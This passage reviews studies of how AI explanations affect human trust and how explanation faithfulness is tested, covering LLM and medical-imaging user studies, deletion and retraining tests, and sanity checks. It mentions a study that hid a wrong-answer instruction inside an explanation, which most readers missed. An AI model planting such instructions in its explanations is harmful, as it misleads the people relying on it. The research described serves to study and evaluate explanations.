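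In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, which the participants could not easily check. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the groups below had 25 people.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
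| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's figures suggest that other explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although it concludes that only the arguments for and against did. The gap between the two columns is 6 points for the answer alone, 16 for the one-sided argument and 21 for each of the other two. The arguments for and against did best at the narrower task of getting people to reject wrong answers. But each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so the differences in the right-hand column could easily be chance.

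### Dermatologists and radiologists

Experts should find explanations easier to check, and wrong photographs did harm non-expert birders more than expert ones. The evidence is less clear among specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each dermatologist examined 16 images with an AI's diagnosis, and later the same images with an added explanation that named and located the features behind the diagnosis.

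The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their scores for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = .013). That gain is less than half an additional correctly classified image per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The benefit did not detectably vary with years of experience.

The explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. The researchers reply that doctors rarely remember medical images, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology. Even if the dermatologists didn't remember the images, they could have become more practised or more careful by the second round.

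The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed. The averages were 19.6 and 14.2 stops without explanations, and 22.7 and 16.7 with them. Disagreement may have caused this closer looking or resulted from it.

The format of an explanation could also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients each. One group had no AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis (p = .040), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

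However, GPT-4 also gave different diagnoses in different formats, and was right more often in some formats. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| First of five possibilities | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

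Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, although the paper credits the reasoning with helping them catch its mistakes. The benefit seems to come from better advice and greater willingness to accept correct advice. In cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusts for GPT-4's correctness still favours the reasoning (p = .016).

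The list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. The researchers suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, but they did not measure this.

### Who changes their mind

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

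When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time. Text and bar charts made them more likely to switch than no explanation did, while highlights had no clear effect. Text had a larger effect on people who had not used AI before, multiplying their odds of switching by about 6.5, though the confidence interval runs from 2 to 22. For people with previous experience of AI, the factor works out to about 1.8 under the paper's model.

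People without AI experience who read the text switched in 77 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent, so they were more selective but also missed more good advice.

Many participants barely read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it also means that people will probably pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake.

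The study was exploratory. The researchers tested the text and bar-chart explanations in a later round with a different AI, so format may not account for all of the difference between giving these explanations and giving none.

### Benefits in the better imaging studies

A systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as low risk for bias.

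The benefits mostly disappear in those eight. The review describes diagnostic results for three of them:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5 per cent of brain scans correctly alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI and 88.5 per cent with an added heatmap. The last step was not significant, and 31 per cent of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.
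- Forty-five emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses when they saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps during real shifts.

The brain-scan study shows why the count of 23 is too high. The review cites the study's rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as an example of a positive effect, although almost all of the rise came from the advice.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and two found that they did. One showed doctors similar past cases and the other showed evidence for and against the diagnosis, but they had only 16 and 10 readers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two further experiments, with non-experts, in which similar examples were the only explanations that improved performance. Unlike heatmaps, examples give people something to compare with the case in front of them. The review also cites a larger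 experiment, outside its main sample, in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance among 92 radiologists.

### Fluency, anchoring and the illusion of explanatory depth

Checking takes effort, but people also misjudge whether they need to check. Researchers often say that wrong advice seems reliable because it is fluent, meaning easy to read. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without examining them closely. Palod and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, but call it speculation.

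After developers trained one language model to write responses that people prefer, raters became worse at spotting some of its wrong answers, and their score fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that more fluent writing hid the errors, but they did not measure fluency, and their raters were language models rather than people. In the experiment on student dropouts, bar charts persuaded people nearly as well as text did, which is another reason for caution about attributing the effect to fluency. A proper test would give people the same content in more and less fluent prose.

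Anchoring is the tendency of a first opinion to pull later judgements towards it. Fok and Weld warn that an explanation can anchor people who see it before forming their own view. The evidence here is better because researchers have varied whether people make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who chose first agreed with the AI less often. The experiment measured the effect of order, but not whether an explanation strengthens the anchoring.

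People can also anchor on their own first choice. In the dropout experiment, participants who took longer to make that choice were less likely to switch. The extra time had not made them more accurate, so better judgement probably doesn't explain their reluctance. But the researchers did not control how long people took, so attachment to the first choice remains an inference.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the classic experiments, in which people felt they understood zippers and bicycles until they had to explain them. In a later study, people who had seen explanations of an AI felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly. Ud Din and colleagues similarly report that 27 eye specialists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's explanations.

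*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) suggests how the illusion arises. People found explanations easiest when they understood well what was stated but poorly what was left out. For example, a customer might understand every line of a refusal letter and still wrongly assume that it lists every factor in the decision.

The illusion of understanding is the best measured of the three causes, because researchers can compare how well people think they understand with how well they do on a test. Those studies establish that the illusion exists, but not that it makes people accept wrong advice. To show that, researchers would need to measure the illusion and the decisions in the same people, then check whether correcting the illusion improves the decisions.

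## Testing an explanation by changing the input

Readers usually cannot tell whether an explanation describes the model accurately, but anyone who can run the model can test the explanation by changing the input. If a feature mattered as much as the explanation indicates, removing it should change the output accordingly. The result does not depend on how plausible the explanation sounds.

### Deletion and insertion curves

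The best-known version is the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed for image models. It has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Remove the top feature, or in an image the top batch of pixels, and run the model again.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, recording the output each time.
4. Plot the outputs as a curve and calculate its average height.

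If the outputs are s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the average height by the trapezoid rule is

(s₀/2 + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + sₙ/2) / n

A low value is good, because it means that the output fell as soon as the supposedly important features had gone. For the customer with all three flags, the test looks like this:

| Order of removal | Scores | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, short address history | 60, 55, 50, 10 | 46.7 |
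| Short address history, missed payment, high debt | 60, 20, 15, 10 | 23.3 |

The letter that wrongly blames the missed payment implies the first order. The six possible orders average 35, so the letter's explanation does worse than a random guess.

The insertion test instead starts with no features and adds the most important first, so a high curve is good. On the loan model, the true order gives scores of 10, 50, 55 and 60, and the curve's average height is 46.7. The wrong order gives an average of 23.3. Insertion adds no new information here because the scoring table adds up separate points.

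The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when features interact. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia if it finds a shadow in either lung, and an X-ray has one in each. An explanation that ranks the left shadow first and the right shadow last gets a perfect insertion score, because the left shadow is enough by itself. Its deletion score is poor, because the model keeps predicting pneumonia until the right shadow is also removed.

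Researchers also use the word "deletion" for different tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that removes the least important features first. If both tests use the same replacement rule, this curve is the insertion curve in reverse, so the two scores always add up to 1.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations only pick out a passage of text, without ranking everything else. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures. Let m be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, x the whole text and r the passage:

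comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, since the model should lose confidence without the passage. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, since the passage alone should support nearly the same prediction. If we use the loan score in place of a probability, the letter about the missed payment has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 45, while a letter about the address history has 40 and 10.

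For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They did the same with a random ranking of the words. LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.19 on film reviews, against 0.06 for the random ranking, and 0.44 on a set of very short texts, against 0.08. The best result on the film reviews was less than half of LIME's on the short texts, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

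The same experiment shows that faithfulness and plausibility can differ. On the film reviews, attention weights (numbers a network uses internally to combine words) were a closer match than LIME to the passages people had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness.

Infidelity checks the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

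average over I of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the bracket is the actual change. On the loan model, attributions of 40, 5 and 5 have an infidelity of 0. Attributions of 4, 0.5 and 0.5 rank the flags in the same order, so they get the same deletion score, but their infidelity is about 446 if the test removes one flag at a time.

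These measures can contradict each other even on a tiny model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct one with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations of the same output:

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
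|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first gets every individual effect exactly right, but its top two features score only 1 by themselves because they work mainly in combination with the others.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct measure. A list of features can mean that they were necessary for the output, that they were sufficient for it, or that changing each one would shift the score by a certain amount, and each measure tests one of these readings. The purpose of the explanation should determine which reading applies. A customer who was refused a loan needs to know what would have changed the decision, so a test of her refusal letter should check whether changing the listed features changes the decision, rather than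 how much it shifts the score.

### Inputs unlike any the model was trained on

Every removal on the loan model leaves a customer who could exist, but removing pixels from a photograph leaves a picture with holes, unlike those the model was trained on. The model's output may then change because the picture is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier might label an oval patch of image on a plain background as a balloon.

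In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

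An explanation that identifies the wrong features can still appear to pass this test. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed features according to the worst possible ranking, with the useless ones first, accuracy still fell quickly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by defining an attribution as faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in those ways. Most deletion tests fail this last condition. Even tests that use familiar-looking inputs are incomplete, because a model may produce the same output from the altered image through different internal computations, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out.

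### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The explanation method scores better the more the new network's accuracy falls. This worked as intended on the 16-feature dataset, where the worst ranking caused no fall in accuracy until the tester began removing the informative features.

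On photographs, popular methods such as plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better. The team trained five networks for each condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, because ROAR trains a new network, it measures how much information about the right answer remains in the images, rather than what the original model used. For the model that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's printed label, a faithful heatmap highlights the label, so ROAR removes the label from every X-ray. The new network then learns to use the lungs instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and if so, the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

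Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model differs from the original, and that accuracy may not fall when other features carry the same information. They replied that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows why this does not follow. Suppose the right answer always equals the first of two features, and the second is noise. An explanation that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible ROAR score for any model, even one that relies on the noise.

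Their experiments, updated in 2026, suggest that this matters in practice. They compared removing random pixels from photographs of birds with removing one random rectangle. When half of each image was removed, retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate with random pixels missing and 28 per cent accurate with a rectangle missing. The rectangle therefore scores much better as an explanation under ROAR, although neither method uses any information about the model. Blurring heatmaps also improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. It improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to reduce such distortions.

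This casts doubt on the original ranking of methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so these two methods may have ranked higher partly because of the shape of their maps.

### How the replacement value reorders the ranking

An evaluator cannot simply remove a pixel, because the model requires a value in its place. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour, partly because blurring small regions did little to fool the classifier. For insertion, they started with a blurred image, partly because this gave every method higher scores.

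The loan model shows how much this choice can affect the result. The calculation above removed a flag by setting it to "no", but a tester could instead replace it with its average among all applicants. As in the earlier SHAP example, nine in ten applicants have a short address history and one in ten has a missed payment. This example also assumes that one in ten has high debt. Replacing the address flag with its average lowers the score by 4 points, and replacing either of the other flags lowers it by 4.5.

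| Order of removal | Flags set to "no" | Flags set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, short address history | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Short address history, missed payment, high debt | 23.3 | 53.7 |

The explanation in the misleading letter now wins, though narrowly, because measuring from the average again gives the common address flag little weight.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the same thing happens with every linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise instead, plain gradient maps score best. They then compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on the replacement used. Someone who wanted a particular method to rank first could probably find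 a replacement that produced that result.

Infidelity has the same weakness. Yeh and colleagues prove that plain gradients are optimal when the changes are tiny, and that Shapley values are optimal when the test removes random groups of features with certain weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives a circular example. Value Zeroing scores features by zeroing them and measuring the effect on the prediction, so in theory no method should beat it on a deletion test that does the same. To weaken the link between method and test, the paper counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the change in probability.

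Insertion rankings looked much more stable in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, but for a bad reason. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, which favour methods that quickly restore a normal-looking picture. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason. It adds that sharply focused maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so the choice of test can also favour one style of heatmap over another.

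### Newer repairs

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) keep the idea of retraining but separate it from the explanations. They train a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, then test every explanation on that copy, removing no more of the input than it was trained to handle. Because the missing parts are random, the copy cannot learn clues from the shapes of the heatmaps, and one round of training is enough to test all explanation methods.

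To check the test, the team added increasing amounts of noise to heatmaps from established methods, so the heatmaps had a known order from best to worst. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when it removed the most important pixels first. A value of 1 means the order was exactly right, and −1 means it was exactly backwards. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs, and Grad-CAM is a method that highlights broad regions.

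| | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Removing a random part of the top features | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity was the only test to get all four orders at least roughly right. But all four tests recovered the order perfectly on these photographs when they removed the least important pixels first, so for images that may be a fix that takes less computation. It would not work everywhere, since on boiler sensor readings the same approach gave scores of only 0.22 for plain removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

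The check assumes that the heatmaps were faithful before noise was added. If a method's maps have little to do with the model, adding noise does not make them less faithful, so there is no true order to recover. F-Fidelity also tests a modified copy of the model, though this copy is much closer to the original than the new networks that ROAR trains.

Picard and colleagues look for a better replacement without changing the model. They generate an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so it carries no information for that model. Existing replacements either left much of the information in place or produced very unusual images. The new one balanced these two problems better, but that does not establish that the resulting rankings are correct.

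Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator can make a faithful explanation look wrong. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the prediction does not change.

Møller and colleagues, by contrast, accept the test as it stands. They train a second network to produce heatmaps with the highest possible insertion score, and on average these heatmaps score better than those from existing methods. This is sensible for anyone who trusts the test. But a score that developers have optimised directly is no longer an independent check, so the team is right to report other measures too. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a deliberately absurd heatmap called Fake-CAM beat leading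 methods on existing measures.

### What a good score means

A good deletion score is evidence only that removing features in a particular way changes this model's output roughly as expected from the explanation. Replacing the removed features with different values may give a different result, and if the model is retrained, the result describes a different model. Published rankings also average over thousands of inputs, so the top-ranked method may still produce a wrong explanation for a particular patient or customer.

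The deletion score doesn't measure whether the reasons are factually correct. The heatmap that highlights a hospital's label should score very well, since hiding the label destroys the prediction, while a text about a real shadow on the lung should score badly. A ward that chose software by its deletion score could end up with a model that is useless for diagnosis, even though its explanations accurately describe how it makes predictions.

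A higher score does not always mean a more faithful explanation. Baer and colleagues note that common removal tests combine faithfulness with how compact and complete an explanation is. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations with better scores help anyone understand a model.

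## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the missing features. Researchers can check explanations more independently by using cases where they already know what a correct explanation looks like. They can invent the rule behind the data, train a model to rely on a cue they planted, or ask experts to mark the evidence. The model may still not rely on the rule, cue or evidence they expect.

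### Data and models with a known rule

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a typical synthetic benchmark. Its simplest dataset has 5,000 invented cases with 20 features each. A linear formula applied to the first five features, plus a little noise, decides which of three classes a case belongs to. The other 15 features are irrelevant, so a correct explanation gives them nothing. The correct share for feature j, one of the five, is

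|wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σ |wₗ(xₗ − x̄ₗ)|

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the formula, xⱼ is its value in this case and x̄ⱼ is its average. Suppose only two features matter, with weights 2 and 1, and they lie 1 and 3 units above average. Their correct shares are then 2/5 and 3/5. The researchers train a network on the data, run each explanation method on it and compare the results with these shares.

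This answer key favors methods that measure from the average, as SHAP does. A plain gradient would do worse on the benchmark, even though the values it gives the two features, 2/3 and 1/3, correctly describe how the score responds to small changes. As with deletion tests, the ranking of methods depends partly on how the benchmark is designed.

For images, the right answer is usually a region. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, and the correct map highlights only the shape. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a distinctive feature to a background signal and records its position.

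Testers then grade a map by how well it overlaps with the true region. Suppose a line has ten points and the planted feature covers points 4, 5 and 6. An explanation gives 35 per cent of total importance to point 7, 30 to point 4, 20 to point 5, 10 to point 8 and 5 to point 6. Common scoring methods produce very different grades for this explanation.

| Score | Definition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
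| Hit rate, or pointing game | Share of cases in which the highest-scoring point is in the true region | A miss |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Points in both the highlighted and the true region, divided by points in either | 0.50, if the top three points count as highlighted |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all importance that falls in the true region | 0.55 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top k points that are in the true region, where k is that region's size | 0.67 |
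| AUC-ROC | Chance that a random point inside the region outscores a random point outside it | 0.81 |

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the model uses the planted feature, but training does not guarantee that it does. For example, a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and a map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but have a low IoU. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* calls it reasonable to assume that the model looks at the shapes, since the backgrounds do not predict the class. However, the model could still rely on only part of a shape.

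*AGOP-IxG* grades explanations only on cases that the network classifies correctly, which were about 921 of 1,000 for the linear dataset and 840 to 851 for two harder ones. This removes cases where the network clearly failed to learn the rule. However, a network can classify a case correctly without using that rule, as the lender's model does when it correctly predicts default from an address.

*XAI-Units* (2025) makes the general objection that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so a right answer derived from the data is trustworthy only if researchers also build the model by hand. The lender's scoring table is such a model, and its 40, 5 and 5 points are beyond dispute. But handmade models are much simpler than the networks that hospitals and banks use, so a method that explains them correctly could still fail on a trained network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework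 for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks for tabular data either define the right answer without reference to the model or work only for particular explanation methods and settings.

### Planted cues

Researchers can also train a network to depend on an irrelevant cue, confirm that it does, and see whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in their training photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network gave the label of the matching animal 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

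Heatmaps from this network did highlight the backgrounds. The team used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the heatmaps with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. When the team weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This second comparison is partly circular, because it compares each method with itself.

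In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. The median rating was 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, depending on the type of heatmap, and 3 or 4 for a normal one. Most noticed that the heatmap highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the faulty model anyway.

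The researchers also planted a different fault by swapping the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. Heatmaps did little to expose it, because the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

### Known and unknown cues

The person checking a real model usually does not know what cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. For a model that sorted the hand X-rays by bone age, they pasted a hospital's "MGH" tag onto every image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

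The researchers first checked whether each network had learned the cue. They took images that the network did not assign to the target class, added the cue and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. They counted a network as faulty if it reassigned more than 85 per cent of the images, and as normal if it reassigned less than 10 per cent. This test is stronger than most synthetic benchmarks because the researchers verified whether each network used the cue.

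The table gives the SSIM results for the tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image: match with a map of the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged image: match with the same map (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
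| Untagged image: match between the two models' maps (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it (second row) as when the model used it (first row). For dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a model uses it when it does not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

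The third row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and sees only untagged images. The paper concludes that the maps would not alert her. The two models' maps did differ, though, since every method except guided backpropagation scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The difference would be hard for her to use, because she has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models might also produce different maps. A heatmap also cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, which is a limit of explaining one case at a time rather than an explanation error.

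The team also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user defines with examples. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, it revealed both with few false alarms, but it did not reveal the blur. They tested a further method, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the model was faulty, this method listed more images with the cue, but again only if the tester knew which images to inspect.

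In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, some participants learned in advance about possible irrelevant cues. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1, definitely not fit for use, to 5, definitely fit. These are the median ratings of the faulty models:

| | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
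| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept activation rejected the faulty models. The other explanations lowered ratings from 4 to 3. But people who saw influential images also gave normal models a 3, which suggests that these images made them more doubtful of models in general.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, that some explanations may help detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The two positions are compatible, because explanations could contain statistical traces of a cue that software can detect but a person looking at a heatmap would miss.

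Planted cues are also unusually simple. Each is strong, sits in a known place, and points to a single class. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner type may affect the whole image, so a heatmap may have no specific region to highlight.

### Scrambling the model's weights

A heatmap cannot be explaining a model if it would look the same for a model that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

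1. Produce a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers, and produce a new heatmap.
3. Continue down through the layers until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in an image without using a model. This may be why guided backpropagation highlighted the hospital tag so brightly in normal models, since a printed tag has sharp edges.

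A bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions had become random. A viewer who saw only each pixel's brightness could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

The team also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks classified over 95 per cent of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Maps from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, even though the networks had not learned to recognise digits.

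The check soon became a way to rank methods, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise. Their first objection concerns the similarity score. For matching patches of two maps, A and B, SSIM is

[ (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] × [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If both maps are random noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the second factor. Pure noise therefore passes with an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they may do well in the check partly for this reason.

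Their second objection is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. In ResNet, a common network design, some connections skip layers, and Binder and colleagues found that its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores after they scrambled one layer. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too, but under the check, that similarity counts as a fault.

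The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. On a photograph of a single bird, a trained network and one with random weights may both respond mainly to the bird, so similar saliency maps are less surprising.

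In a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which reversed its result in the scrambling check. They do not dispute that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, and their second objection is weaker once every weight is random. The check remains useful for catching maps that barely depend on the model, but neither passing it nor ranking high on it is evidence of faithfulness.

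### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often use experts' markings as the answer key. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the answer key, and three others outlined the findings independently to show how well people agree. The main comparison used only findings the model had detected correctly.

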